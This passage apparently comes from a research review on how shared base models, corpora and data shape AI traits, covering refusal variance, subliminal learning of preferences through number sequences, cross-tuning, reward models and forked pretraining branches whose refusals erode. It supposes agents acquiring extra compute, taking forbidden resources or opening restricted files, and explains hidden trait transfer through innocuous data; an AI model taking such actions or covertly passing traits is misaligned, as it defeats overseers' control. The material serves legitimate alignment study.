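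These percentages are shares of a fairly small total variation. After correction, each corpus's average non-refusal rate was between 0.25 and 0.35. Individual models differed enough that comparing two corpora using one model from each would have contradicted the comparison of six-model averages in 23.4% of cases. Using three base models per corpus, with one post-training seed each, would reduce the standard error of a corpus's average from 3.4 percentage points to about 2.

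Changing the safety data had a larger effect than any of this. The average non-refusal rate of models trained on the main corpus fell from 0.49 to 0.25, according to the classifier's uncorrected labels. Part of that fall may be due to the classifier, which seems to have mislabeled fewer refusals as non-refusals in the second set of models.

A finished model's refusal rate also reflects several stages of training. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compares models that branched from one pretraining run and then received identical post-training. One branch may refuse more than another because it already refused more after supervised fine-tuning, or because preference optimization then reduced its refusal less. The paper therefore measures refusal before and after that last stage. Chang and colleagues split the variance using only finished models, so their results cannot show at which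 stage the corpus or the run made a difference.

### How far the results extend

The effect of corpus may be small partly because the corpora overlap. Magnusson and colleagues built many of them as variants of a few existing datasets, and Chang and colleagues group them into five families by source. Of the 300 pairs of corpora, 76 match two corpora from the same family, so about a quarter of the different-corpus pairs involve variants of the same material.

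The results for individual corpora are mixed. Models trained on the 3% of documents that a classifier rated most educational correlate with models from other corpora at only 0.647. This gives their corpus an effect of 0.146, close to its run effect of 0.179, which suggests that a sufficiently unusual corpus can matter about as much as the run. But these models also refused least often, so the low correlation may have more to do with a difference in overall refusal or ability than with anything specific they learned from the text. C4 has a corpus effect of just 0.010. Because C4 is the only member of its family, overlap between variants cannot explain this small effect, although C4 is still general web text like much of the material in the other families.

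The corpus effect can also depend on post-training. For the main corpus and two mixtures that contain it, the effect was 0.009 with the first safety dataset and 0.034 with the second.

Most of the intervals show how much a result might change with different prompts but the same models, not how much it might change with newly trained models. The intervals for the main result also account for variation between corpora. For the main corpus, the run effect is 0.173, with a standard error of 0.023 estimated by leaving out one base model at a time. This leaves little doubt that the run effect exists. The gain of 0.030 from repeating a seed and the differences of about 0.04 between model sizes are much less certain.

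To investigate what the run effect in refusal consists of, Chang and colleagues examined a direction in each model's internal activity that separates harmful instructions from harmless ones. Each prompt's value along this direction tends to be higher when the model refuses. In 12 comparisons on the main corpus, they replaced one model's values, prompt by prompt, with those of a model from another run. The similarity between the two models' patterns of refusal rose about halfway from the usual level for a same-corpus pair to the level for siblings, while the altered model's average refusal rate hardly changed. When they assigned the values to the wrong prompts, the two models became less alike.

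So about half of the difference between runs, at least in this corpus, is associated with how strongly each prompt registers as something to refuse. Two models might both have learned to refuse harmful requests but differ in which unusually worded requests they classify as harmful. If so, the run effect reflects where their training failed to generalise, and they could still have the same goal.

Developers also train refusal directly, with tens of thousands of examples, whereas an agent may acquire a goal that nobody demonstrated. An agent's goals may depend on rewards over long tasks, which these models never received. The run effect for a tendency such as acquiring extra computing power could be much larger than 0.173 or close to zero, and the refusal results are not evidence for either.

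## Preferences passed between models that share weights, data order or corpus

The refusal study compared models that had not been trained on one another's output. When one model writes training data for another, it can pass on a trait unrelated to the data. This is called subliminal learning. For example, a teacher model that prefers owls writes sequences of numbers, and a student model trained on them also comes to prefer owls.

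Cloud, Le and colleagues described the effect in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (*Nature*, 2026). They found that it largely required the teacher and student to have the same base model, which suggested that shared ancestry was essential. Tang and colleagues tested this in October 2026 by varying what the two models shared, one property at a time.

### The theorem for models with the same weights

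Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem about a teacher and a student that start from the same weights. If the student takes one small training step toward the teacher's outputs, that step cannot point away from the change that made the teacher different. This holds even if the outputs are unrelated to the teacher's trait. Zhang and Chen (2026) give the core of the argument in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*.

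Let *θ*₀ be the shared starting weights. Training the teacher to have the preference changes its weights by a small amount Δ. The student still has the weights *θ*₀ and learns about the teacher only through its outputs, such as numbers. These differ from the student's own outputs by approximately:

output gap ≈ *J*Δ

*J* is the Jacobian, a table showing how much each output changes when each weight changes slightly. The student then takes one gradient step of size *η* to reduce the gap:

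student's step = *η* *J*ᵀ*J*Δ

Multiplying this step by the teacher's change, weight by weight, and adding up the products gives the overlap between the two:

overlap = Δ · (*η* *J*ᵀ*J*Δ) = *η*‖*J*Δ‖²

The right-hand side is a sum of squares, so it can't be negative, and it is zero only if the teacher's change has no effect on the outputs that the student imitates. Suppose a network had two weights, the teacher changed them by 1 and 2, and those outputs depended only on the first weight. The student would move its first weight in the teacher's direction and leave the second unchanged, recovering part of the teacher's change.

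Let *L* be a loss that falls as the preference grows, and suppose the teacher took one small gradient step on it, so that Δ = −*ε*∇*L*. Because of this overlap, the student's step changes *L* by about −(*η*/*ε*)‖*J*Δ‖², which is never positive. The student's preference therefore grows or stays the same, although the student has seen no example of it. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) derives a similar result for a classifier trained on a single example.

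The argument depends on both models having the same Jacobian, *J*. If they start from different weights, their Jacobians differ, and the output gap also includes every difference that existed before the teacher acquired its preference. The student's step could then strengthen the preference, weaken it or leave it unchanged. The theorem gives no guarantee in this case, but it does not rule out transfer.

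The theorem also covers only one training step. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested longer training with small networks that classify handwritten digits. The teacher learned the digits, while the student learned only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. The student still classified 55% of real digits correctly on average. On 78% of steps, imitating the teacher also moved the student toward better digit classification, though the two directions were almost perpendicular. When the researchers removed this small shared component from each step, accuracy fell to 10%, no better than guessing, although the student matched the teacher's extra outputs as well as before.

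For language models, the "starting weights" in the theorem are those at the start of fine-tuning, so the teacher and student must come from the same base model. Two base models that began pretraining with the same random weights but were trained on the same text in different orders end up with different weights, so the theorem doesn't apply to a teacher from one and a student from the other.

### Transfer between different base models

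*Beyond Owls* (2026) also found almost no transfer between different base models, this time for a skill rather than a preference. A teacher trained to count letters wrote answers to general instructions. Training on these answers raised the letter-counting accuracy of a student from the teacher's own base model by 16.8 percentage points in one setup and 32.5 in another. A student from a different base model, Nemotron, reached 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control. Nemotron could learn the skill, since direct training raised its accuracy to 80.9%.

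Other experiments found weak transfer between different base models. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes students trained on a million number sequences from a Qwen model that had been told to love cats. A student based on the same Qwen model named the cat as its favourite animal in 57% to 80% of answers, depending on the settings. A student based on Meta's Llama did so in a few percent of answers, compared with none of 1,000 before training. Each setting had only one training seed, but smaller runs with two seeds showed the same gap.

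Qwen and Llama differ in their weights, corpus, size and architecture, so this comparison cannot show which difference weakens the transfer.

### Varying one shared property at a time

Tang and colleagues used small base models with known training histories. Most were 160-million-parameter versions of Pythia, nearly all pretrained on the Pile. Some pairs shared initial weights but had different data orders, and others differed in both. The researchers trained new models for the pairs that shared only data order, because the published ones were mislabelled. They also used one-billion-parameter OLMo models from DataDecide, trained on three corpora: Dolma 1.7, DCLM and C4.

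The researchers fine-tuned each teacher to complete 50 statements, such as "My favorite animal is the", with one animal. The teacher then continued lists of random numbers. The researchers filtered out badly formatted sequences and trained each student on 10,000 of the rest. They measured the student's preference as the average probability it gave the animal's name as the next word in 50 new statements. Control students trained on numbers from the teacher's base model, which had not been fine-tuned to prefer the animal.

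Many combinations of training settings produced little transfer, so an average could have hidden a real effect. The researchers therefore counted exceedances, meaning students that gave the target animal a higher probability than any control student did for the same pair of base models and the same animal. For example, if the highest probability any control for a pair gives "dog" is 3%, a student of the dog-loving teacher counts only if it gives "dog" more than 3%.

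The gain in the table is the student's probability minus the probability of the control trained with the same settings, in percentage points. Both gain columns include only cases where the student's probability was higher than the control's.

| Teacher and student | Runs with an exceedance | Median gain | 95th percentile of gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pythia, 160 million parameters** | | | |
| Same base model | 97% | 35.3 | 86.1 |
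| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 | 34.9 |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 | 8.0 |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 | 9.4 |
| **OLMo, 1 billion parameters** | | | |
| Same base model | 86% | 9.6 | 30.2 |
| Same initial weights, different corpus | 37% | 2.1 | 5.5 |
| Different initial weights, same corpus | 48% | 3.4 | 8.1 |
| Different initial weights and corpus | 37% | 2.5 | 6.4 |
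| **Different sizes or architectures** | | | |
| Pythia with 160 million and 410 million parameters | 18% | 1.9 | 12.2 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 | 7.6 |

Every condition had far more exceedances than chance would produce. The researchers checked this by randomly reassigning the control label 20,000 times among runs with the same settings. For Pythia pairs that shared only data order, 95% of the reassignments gave at most 264 exceedances, while the experiment gave 957. The result was less clear for some animals. For example, the lion preference produced 98 exceedances in this condition, below its threshold of 100.

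No single shared property in the table is therefore necessary for transfer, but transfer is much stronger when the teacher and student have the same base model. The percentages rank the other conditions only roughly, because they cover different mixtures of animals and training settings. The researchers also compared conditions with the same student settings, counting all students. For the dog preference in Pythia, students with the teacher's base model gained 38 points more than students that shared only its initial weights. Those students gained 7.8 points more than students that shared only data order, and 6.8 points more than students that shared neither. Sharing data order made no significant difference to the average gain.

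Repeating a pretraining run did not reproduce the advantage of having the same base model. Tang and colleagues retrained the original Pythia model with the same initial weights, data order and version of the training program, but on different hardware. Transfer between the copy and the original was only about as strong as between models that shared initial weights but not data order. This fits the refusal study, in which repeating a seed reproduced little of the run effect.

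In OLMo, the advantage of shared initial weights disappeared. Students with the teacher's own base model gained 8 to 9 points more than students in the other three conditions, which did not differ significantly from one another. The results may differ between the two families because the Pythia models with the same initial weights were trained on the same corpus in different orders, while the OLMo models with the same initial weights were trained on different corpora. Training on different text might remove a similarity that remains when only the order changes. But the OLMo experiments also used a different animal, the elephant, and other settings, so this explanation needs to be tested separately.

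The OLMo results also allow a comparison of siblings, same-corpus pairs and different-corpus pairs. Sharing a base model increased transfer by 8.3 points compared with sharing only a corpus. The p-value was 0.1, the lowest possible with three pairs of models in each group. Sharing a corpus increased transfer by only 0.8 points compared with sharing neither corpus nor initial weights, and this difference was not significant. Sharing a base model also had the larger effect for refusal, although that comparison measured unaided similarity rather than transfer.

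Some of the Pythia results come from unusually heavy training. The strongest transfer between different base models often appeared only after training that also made the students worse at predicting ordinary text. OLMo students hardly got worse at this. The researchers tested preferences for animals in most experiments and for trees and colours in a few.

### Good teachers and good students

The strength of transfer can also change considerably when two base models swap the roles of teacher and student, even if they have the same size and architecture. Tang and colleagues tested this by using checkpoints from one Pythia pretraining run as teachers and students for one another. The checkpoint at step 85,000 passed its preference to later checkpoints more strongly than to itself, but acquired little from any teacher.

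The researchers could describe most of the variation by giving each checkpoint one number as a teacher and another as a student:

transfer ≈ teacher's strength × student's receptiveness

With a correction for how close the checkpoints were in training, this statistical model explained 95% to 98% of the variation in thirteen grids of Pythia checkpoints. Transfer between two copies of one language model may therefore be weak because the model is a poor student, even if it is a strong teacher, so weak transfer does not mean that the model is safe to learn from. The similarity measures in a study of ancestry are the same in both directions, so they cannot distinguish how well a model teaches from how well it learns.

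### Learning from the teacher's probabilities

The number experiments train the student only on the words or numbers that the teacher picked. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text itself, and the teacher gives a probability for every possible next token at each position. Training then reduces the difference between the student's probabilities *p* and the teacher's probabilities *q*, measured as:

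difference = Σ *p* × log(*p* / *q*)

The sum is over all tokens and is zero when the two sets of probabilities are equal. This gives the student much more information than the teacher's choices alone.

Tang and colleagues gave teacher models a preference for an animal through documents that portrayed it as widely loved. Students then continued passages from the Pile, and the researchers discarded any continuation that mentioned animals. They tested all 100 teacher-student pairings of ten Pythia base models for two animals, and fewer pairings for four others. Every student ended up with a stronger preference than its control. Students that shared their teacher's base model had no consistent advantage over the others.

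The effect extended to larger models and other families. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 combinations, including pairs from Pythia and AMD's OLMo and pairs from two generations of Qwen. In 13 of the 30, a teacher from another base model influenced the student more than a teacher from the student's own base model did. In all four failures, the teacher had at least one billion parameters and the student was the smallest Pythia model.

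Shared ancestry may matter less in on-policy distillation because the signal is less hidden. The training text contains no animals, but the teacher still gives the student a probability for the word "bear" at every position. When the loss used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens, removing 43 animal names from the calculation greatly reduced transfer between models with the same base. Almost no transfer remained from the 160-million-parameter Pythia model to the 410-million-parameter one. On-policy distillation can therefore pass a preference between unrelated models partly because the student is trained directly on the probabilities that reveal the teacher's favoured animal.

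### Competing explanations

One explanation is that the student must share the teacher's starting weights. The theorem supports this, as does an experiment in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026). They suggest that a network contains connections unrelated to meaning, such as between cats and certain numbers, and that a student with the same connections can trace the numbers back to cats. To test this, they added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy model as both teacher and student. Transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Google's Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama. If transfer depended mainly on meaningful associations, the noise should have weakened it.

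The noise experiment shows that shared accidents can strengthen transfer, but not that transfer requires them. The results of Tang and colleagues are evidence against such a requirement, since preferences passed between models with different initial weights, sizes and architectures. Shared weights cannot explain why transfer changes during pretraining. Two copies of an early Pythia checkpoint have identical weights, yet little preference passed between them through number sequences. Transfer rose sharply only later, at a time that varied between runs. The theorem is compatible with this because it guarantees the direction of a step, not its size.

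*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers a weaker version of the explanation. It treats the teacher's preference as a fixed direction added to the network's internal activity. The student learns to imitate this direction. Part of the direction is specific to one model, so transfer to other models is weaker but still possible. That fits the number experiments better than a strict requirement for shared weights does.

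Separate networks may also form similar connections because they learn from similar text. Hadley and Gultepe say that a shared start would be unnecessary if this happened. It could explain both the transfer between separate runs and the growth of transfer during pretraining. But models trained on the same corpus still passed on far less than models with the same weights, so similar text is not enough for strong transfer. The OLMo results also show no clear benefit from sharing a corpus, but all three OLMo corpora contain large amounts of ordinary web text, which weakens this evidence against the explanation.

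The signal could also lie in how often the teacher uses each number. Tang and colleagues counted the first numbers in a teacher's sequences, then took sequences from the untuned base model and replaced every number with a random draw at the teacher's frequencies. This destroyed any pattern in the order of the numbers. In Pythia, the new sequences kept 40% to 92% of the original transfer, depending on the animal and the model. Reassigning the teacher's frequencies to other numbers with as many digits reduced transfer, nearly to the level of the controls in five of six comparisons. Transfer therefore depends on which numbers are common, not just on how unevenly the teacher uses them.

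OLMo kept only 5% to 36% of the transfer, which counts against frequencies as a general explanation. Tang and colleagues also cite earlier experiments with GPT-4.1 nano, Qwen and Gemma, in which shuffling numbers across the teacher's answers removed most of the effect. In those models, the signal seems to depend on the numbers' order or their connection to the prompt.

Number frequencies also do not fully explain how a preference passes to the student. A student that sees one number unusually often still needs some connection between that number and dogs. The connection could come from shared weights or from similar training, so the explanations can each be partly right. The frequency tests used teachers and students from the same pretraining run, so they do not show what transmits a preference between models from separate runs.

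### What the student actually acquires

A student may learn something related to the teacher's preference instead of the preference itself. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, trained students on number sequences from a teacher told to love cats or a teacher told to hate them. When asked which animal they loved, students of the cat-loving teacher named the cat in 42% of answers and students of the cat-hating teacher in 39%, compared with 8% for the original model. Both groups seem to have learned to think of cats, regardless of which instruction their teacher received. For the colour crimson, the instruction made a large difference. Students named it as their favourite in 65% of answers when the teacher was told to love it and in 3% when the teacher was told to hate it.

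The effect can also spread to related traits. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) found that numbers from a teacher that preferred emerald could raise a student's probability of "green" more than that of "emerald". In 75% of 900 tests with teachers and students from the same model, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own. A test for the teacher's exact trait could therefore miss much of the transfer. Other traits tended to gain more when their effect on the teacher's number frequencies was more similar to that of the teacher's own trait, with correlations of about 0.3 to 0.6.

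*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that the effect in Qwen weakened or vanished when the system prompt, the standing instruction before a conversation, differed between training and testing. A preference that depends on a particular system prompt is weak evidence of a goal, which should persist across situations. LoRA fine-tunes a small set of added weights instead of the whole network. Tang and colleagues found transfer without LoRA, but only with one of the two training algorithms they tried.

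### How transfer can mislead a study of ancestry

These experiments measure how easily a trait passes from one model to another. Strong transfer between models with the same base does not mean that such models are more likely to develop the same goal without any contact. The researchers trained the teacher to have the preference, and the control students didn't acquire it.

Transfer can, however, distort a study of unaided similarity. Suppose X1 and X2 are base models from separate runs on one corpus, and both choose a certain option 10% of the time after ordinary post-training. A researcher then adds examples written by a fine-tuned copy of X1 that prefers this option. The examples never mention the option, but models based on X1 now choose it 45% of the time and models based on X2 only 12%. (These numbers are invented.) Models based on X1 still agree with each other but now differ from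 those based on X2. The researcher finds a run effect and may conclude that X1's pretraining produced the preference, when it came from the fine-tuned copy.

In the statistical model from earlier, this difference belongs to *RP*, the particular response of one base model to one post-training procedure, but that does not explain where the preference came from. To find out, the researcher can have a fine-tuned copy of X2 with the same preference write a second set of examples. If models based on X2 now acquire the preference more strongly, the relationship between teacher and student is responsible.

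On-policy distillation can cause the opposite mistake. If every model learns from the same teacher, the models can become alike regardless of ancestry, which hides a run effect. Records of which model produced each part of the training data are therefore as important as records of the base models.

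## Experiments that change the post-training data or the pretraining text

The experiments on refusal and number sequences compared models with different amounts of shared ancestry. Other experiments vary the data. Some give several base models the same post-training data and check whether the models become alike. Others change a small part of one model's pretraining text and keep the rest of its training the same.

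### Swapping instruction data between two base models

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) studied cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from rational judgement. In one version of a test for anchoring, for example, a model decides what share of some equipment to allocate to a purpose. In the other, it makes the same decision after being asked whether it intends to allocate more than 74%. If it then picks a higher share, the irrelevant number has influenced its answer. The bias score compares the answers to the two versions and runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no systematic effect. The study covers 32 biases, most with 1,000 test cases each.

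Itzhak and colleagues used two base models, OLMo-7B from Ai2 and T5-11B from Google. Developers had already fine-tuned OLMo on a collection of instructions and answers called Tulu-2, and T5 on another called Flan. The researchers trained each base model on each collection separately, with three seeds per combination, which gave 12 models. They call this design cross-tuning. To save money, they used LoRA and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000.

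One of the biases is belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by how believable its conclusion is rather than by its logic. The table gives the average score over three seeds for logically valid arguments.

| Base model | Trained on Tulu-2 | Trained on Flan |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | −0.20 | −0.23 |
| T5-11B | 0.08 | 0.10 |

The direction of the bias depends on the base model, and swapping the data hardly changes the score. But the example is favourable to this finding, because the researchers chose OLMo and T5 partly for their opposite scores on this test.

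To compare models on all the biases at once, the researchers treated each model's scores as a point in space. They grouped the models by base model or by instruction data and calculated how well each grouping fitted. For one model, the silhouette score is:

silhouette = (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*)

Here *a* is the model's average distance to the other models in its group, and *b* is its average distance to the models in the other group. A score near 1 means the groups are compact and far apart, and a score near 0 means they overlap. When the researchers grouped the 32-score profiles by base model, the average distance was 1.183 within groups and 1.327 between them. With these averages, the formula gives 0.109, close to the reported score of 0.104.

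| Scores compared | Random groups | Grouped by instruction data | Grouped by base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo and T5, 32 bias scores | 0.014 | 0.028 | 0.104 |
| OLMo and T5, 6,000 scores for single scenarios | 0.006 | 0.034 | 0.066 |
| Llama 2 and Mistral, scores for single scenarios | −0.001 | 0.014 | 0.096 |

The last row comes from six public models that other groups fine-tuned without LoRA, so LoRA alone probably doesn't explain the result. In every row, the base model predicts the pattern of biases better than the instruction data does. But all the scores are close to 0, so even models that share a base model form only loose groups.

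Correlating the published scores as in the refusal study, after averaging over seeds, gives a mean correlation of about 0.41 for profiles that share a base model, 0.29 for those that share only instruction data and 0.26 for those that share neither. The ranking is the same, but each mean comes from only two pairs. The OLMo and T5 models trained on Tulu-2, which share only instruction data, correlate at 0.37, higher than the 0.33 between the two groups of T5 models, which share a base model.

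The figures are low partly because the same training did not reliably produce the same biases. The three OLMo models trained on Tulu-2 scored −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 for status-quo bias, the preference for leaving things as they are. With 1,000 test cases per score, differences this large are not sampling noise. Siblings in the refusal study, by contrast, were almost identical. Ordinary instruction data doesn't directly reward or punish status-quo bias, so chance may affect it more than it affects refusal.

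### Reward models trained on the same preferences

A reward model is a language model trained to score answers, usually on pairs of answers labeled by which one people preferred. Developers use its scores as the reward in reinforcement learning. Christian and colleagues tested whether these scores also reflect the base model. They used the test described earlier, which compares words about individual achievement ("agency") with words about relationships ("communion").

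The researchers first compared ten public reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. For questions about the best thing in the world, the Llama group ranked agency words higher than the Gemma group did, and the Gemma group ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed for questions about the worst thing. On average, the ten highest-scoring answers included five communion words and no agency words for a Gemma-based model, compared with 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for a Llama-based model.

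Public reward models also differ in their training data, so the researchers trained their own from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical data and settings. On a dataset of about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two models was widest at the start, narrowed over roughly the first 4,000 of 9,578 training steps, and then stayed about the same.

They repeated the experiment with between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs from a second dataset. The gap shrank with more data, and closing it seemed to require about 100,000 pairs or more. But a reward model based on Qwen, which favoured communion even more than Gemma, still differed from the other two after the most training. Some public reward models still had a wide gap after more than 630,000 pairs, possibly because their developers had used a method that preserves more of the original language model.

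Meta or Google had already post-trained each starting model, so that earlier training could have caused the gap. However, the pretrained versions of the two models differ in the same direction.

The researchers also compared the starting models directly. Suppose one model gives a word probability *p* and another gives it *q*. The second model behaves as if someone had fine-tuned the first with a reward that rises with log(*q*/*p*). This ratio can be huge for words that neither model would ever say, so the researchers multiplied it by the average of the two probabilities:

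score = ½(*p* + *q*) × log(*q*/*p*)

If *p* is 0.10 and *q* is 0.40, the score is 0.25 × 1.39, or about 0.35. A word whose probability rises from one in a billion to one in a million has a larger ratio but scores only about 0.000003. The researchers calculated scores for 21 pairs of Gemma and Llama models with up to 70 billion parameters. In all 21, Llama favoured "freedom" over "love" relative to Gemma, and the difference generally grew with model size, so larger models from the two families did not converge on this preference.

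A reward model can also pass its base model's preferences to the models it is used to train. If two developers train unrelated models with the same Llama-based reward model, both models may acquire some of Llama's preference for agency.

### Training a preference directly

The October 2026 study by Liu and colleagues trained models directly on the preference it measured, using the poll questions described earlier, on which two groups of Americans have different majority answers. In contrast, the preference pairs used by Christian and colleagues were mostly not about agency or communion, and Tulu-2 and Flan were not about cognitive biases.

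Researchers made 11 training sets in which the share of examples with one group's answers ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. They trained three base models on these sets: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and OLMo-2-7B. Every model first received supervised fine-tuning. Some then received preference optimization, reinforcement learning or both, in either order.

All three base models moved toward whichever group supplied more of the answers. The choice and order of training methods had more effect than the base model on how much they exaggerated the majority view. The preference also spread to questions outside the training set, though less strongly. On those questions, the models' answers changed mainly as a group's share of the training answers rose from 30% to 70%.

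A base model can therefore influence a trait more than the post-training data do if the data barely address that trait, and less if the data teach it directly. An agent's goals could fall into either category, depending on whether its developer trains them directly.

Liu and colleagues also tested how easily further training removes a preference. They gave Llama models preferences ranging from entirely Republican answers to almost entirely Democratic ones. A second round of supervised fine-tuning removed all of these preferences when each party supplied 40% to 60% of the answers. Preference optimization on an evenly balanced set changed the models' preferences little, and removing an extreme preference this way required a set in which most answers came from the other party. Whether an earlier influence survives later training therefore depends on the training method as well as the data.

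### Why these experiments cannot separate weights from corpus

Cross-tuning can show whether models resemble each other more when they share a base model or when they share post-training data, but not why sharing a base model matters, because the base models differ in more than their weights. OLMo and T5 also differ in pretraining corpus, size and architecture, and Llama and Gemma come from different companies with different corpora.

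These experiments therefore measure only *w* + *c* from the opening example, the combined effect of sharing a network and a corpus. For refusal, a comparison that held the corpus fixed attributed most of this effect to the network, but the split may be different for cognitive biases and word preferences.

Itzhak and colleagues conclude that biases come mainly from pretraining, which could mean either the corpus or the particular network. They suggest several features of the corpus as possible causes, including its composition and filtering, but did not test them.

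### Why a fork is the mirror image of a new seed

Training on the same text with a new seed produces a different network. In a fork, copies of one partly trained network, called branches, continue training on different text.

| Comparison | What the two models share | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| New seed | The corpus and training settings | The initial weights and data order, and therefore the whole trained network |
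| Fork | The same partly trained network and all the text it has read | The text after the fork |

Comparing two branches that start from the same network shows how much a change in the training text matters. Forking a run also takes much less compute than doing a second run from scratch, because the branches share all the training before the split.

Forked branches still differ partly by chance, since training can amplify tiny differences after the split. To measure this, the researcher can train two more branches on the same text in different orders. If these two differ as much as the branches trained on different text, the experiment has not shown that the text had an effect.

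A single fork also cannot show whether the text would affect another network in the same way. The researcher can test this by forking two pretraining runs and continuing one copy of each on text A and the other on text B. In the invented example below, each figure is the share of situations in which the finished model takes forbidden resources.

| Pretraining run | Text A | Text B | Effect of B instead of A |
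|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 10% | 40% | +30 points |
| Run 2 | 20% | 25% | +5 points |

A researcher would conclude that text B has a large effect on this behaviour if they had only run 1, and a small effect if they had only run 2. With both runs, they can see that the effect depends on the network, which they couldn't learn from comparing seeds or from a single fork.

Another limit of forks is that they test only the effects of training text introduced after the split, so a late fork provides little evidence about text used early in pretraining.

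### Six branches from one pretraining run

*Similar Models Learn Differently* describes an experiment on six copies of a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model that had been trained on 49 billion tokens. The researchers trained each copy on another 500 million tokens, about 1% of the earlier amount, using a different type of text for each. The six types were ordinary web pages, web pages chosen by a different filter, discussions of how AI models should behave, safety text, mathematics, and synthetic educational material. The safety text contained harmful requests, unsafe draft answers, and critiques of those drafts.

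Every branch then received the same supervised fine-tuning on 100,000 examples, some of which taught it to refuse harmful requests. After this stage, the web branch refused 89.5% of harmful requests and the safety branch 88.2%. Next came preference optimization on 60,000 pairs of answers chosen for general helpfulness. All the branches became less likely to refuse. The researchers measured this loss, which they call erosion:

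erosion = refusal rate after fine-tuning − refusal rate after preference optimization

The table gives the erosion in percentage points, averaged over three post-training seeds. It also includes models that went straight from the shared starting point to post-training.

| Test of harmful requests | No added text | Web text | Safety text |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 21.6 | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| BeaverTails | 36.7 | 33.0 | 27.8 |
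| XSTest | 55.0 | 51.9 | 35.7 |
| Average | 37.8 | 32.2 | 24.0 |

The safety branch started slightly below the web branch and finished above it, at roughly 64% against 57%. The other texts gave little consistent protection, except for the synthetic educational material, which helped on some tests. The discussions of how AI should behave contained more explicit refusal phrases than the safety text, so the safety branch was probably not just repeating such phrases.

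The timing of the text also mattered. In another experiment, two branches were trained on the same safety text and filtered web text, but in opposite orders. Average erosion was about 21 points when the safety text came last and 36 points when it came first.

The three seeds in these results vary only the post-training, so chance differences while the branches trained on their added text could have contributed to the gap. Chance is unlikely to explain all of it, because the advantage of safety text reappeared in a new branch trained on each safety document only once, and in a similar experiment with Pythia. The Pythia branches lost 25.3 points with web text and 10.5 with safety text, though their starting refusal rates were less closely matched.

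The gap also appeared when the researchers replaced preference optimization with reinforcement learning on arithmetic. Both branches learned to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers about equally well, with final accuracies of 59.4% and 58.7%. Refusal fell by 16.9 points in the web branch and 6.1 points in the safety branch, although the reward had nothing to do with refusal.

The effect was much weaker in models trained on more text before the fork. The same 500 million tokens reduced average erosion by 9.1 points when the fork came at 49 billion tokens, by 3.0 points at 504 billion and by about 0.5 points at 4 trillion. These figures include some test prompts that overlap with the safety text. The 3.0-point reduction varied so much between seeds that it is compatible with no effect. Adding a small safety dataset to a long pretraining run is therefore unlikely to give the protection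 seen at the early fork.

The safety text also made the model refuse more harmless requests, so it produced a general tendency to refuse rather than better judgement. When the researchers asked questions about personality and values, the branches differed in no consistent direction, and their ranking for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) changed with the scoring method. The experiment is therefore evidence about how easily a model loses its refusals, and gives no reason to think that the branches had different values.

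### What a matched score can hide

After supervised fine-tuning, the web and safety branches had similar refusal rates, and a developer who looked only at those rates would have treated the branches as interchangeable. The evidence that the rates were equal is weak, since the difference had a p-value of 0.069 with only three seeds per branch. A test across all six branches gave an *F* value of 3.3, just above the usual significance threshold of about 3.1 for 18 models. However, the safety branch had the lower refusal rate, so a higher starting point can't explain why it finished ahead.

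Two models can have the same refusal rate but differ in how close they are to giving a different answer. Suppose two models always give their most probable response. One has a 55% probability of refusing a request and the other has a 95% probability, so both refuse. Further training then reduces the log-odds of refusal, log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), by 1 in both models. The first model now complies because its probability of refusing falls to 31%, while the second still refuses because its probability only falls to 87%.

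This may be what happened to the two branches, but the researchers did not establish the mechanism. In a check with one seed, preference optimization changed the weights of both branches by almost exactly the same amount, so a smaller weight change does not explain why the safety branch kept its refusals.

Liu and colleagues found a similar hidden difference between models with matching scores for political preferences. They compared Llama models that ended with a clear preference for Democratic answers but had different preferences after their first stage of training. They then tried to push the models toward Republican answers. The table gives the share of Democratic answers that became Republican, for models trained in two stages.

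| Preference after the first stage | Prompt tells the model to pick the Republican answer | Researchers partly undo the final stage's weight changes |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic | 14% | 1% |
| Neutral | 39% | 13% |
| Republican | 2% | 59% |

Partly undoing the final stage had the largest effect on models that had once preferred Republican answers, which is not surprising because it restored some of their earlier training. But these models also gave way to the prompt least often, at 2%, so no single measure of stability would have described them well. The groups contain few models, so the exact figures may not hold for others.

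The same problem could affect a study of agents' goals. If two agents trained on different corpora both leave a restricted file alone after post-training, the researcher may conclude that the corpora had no effect. But if both agents then go through the same reinforcement learning and only one starts opening the file, they probably already differed before that stage. The researcher should therefore measure the agents before and after each stage, and include a stage of further training that does not target the behaviour being measured.

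### Adding text about how AI systems behave

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) deliberately varied how the pretraining text portrays AI, whereas the 25 corpora in the refusal study differed in many ways but weren't designed to differ in that one. The paper compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each pretrained on about 550 billion tokens. One was trained on unfiltered text, and another on text from which a filter had removed most of the material about AI. The other two were trained on unfiltered text plus synthetic documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations, which made up about 1% of the total. The AI systems behaved well in one model's synthetic documents and badly in the other's.

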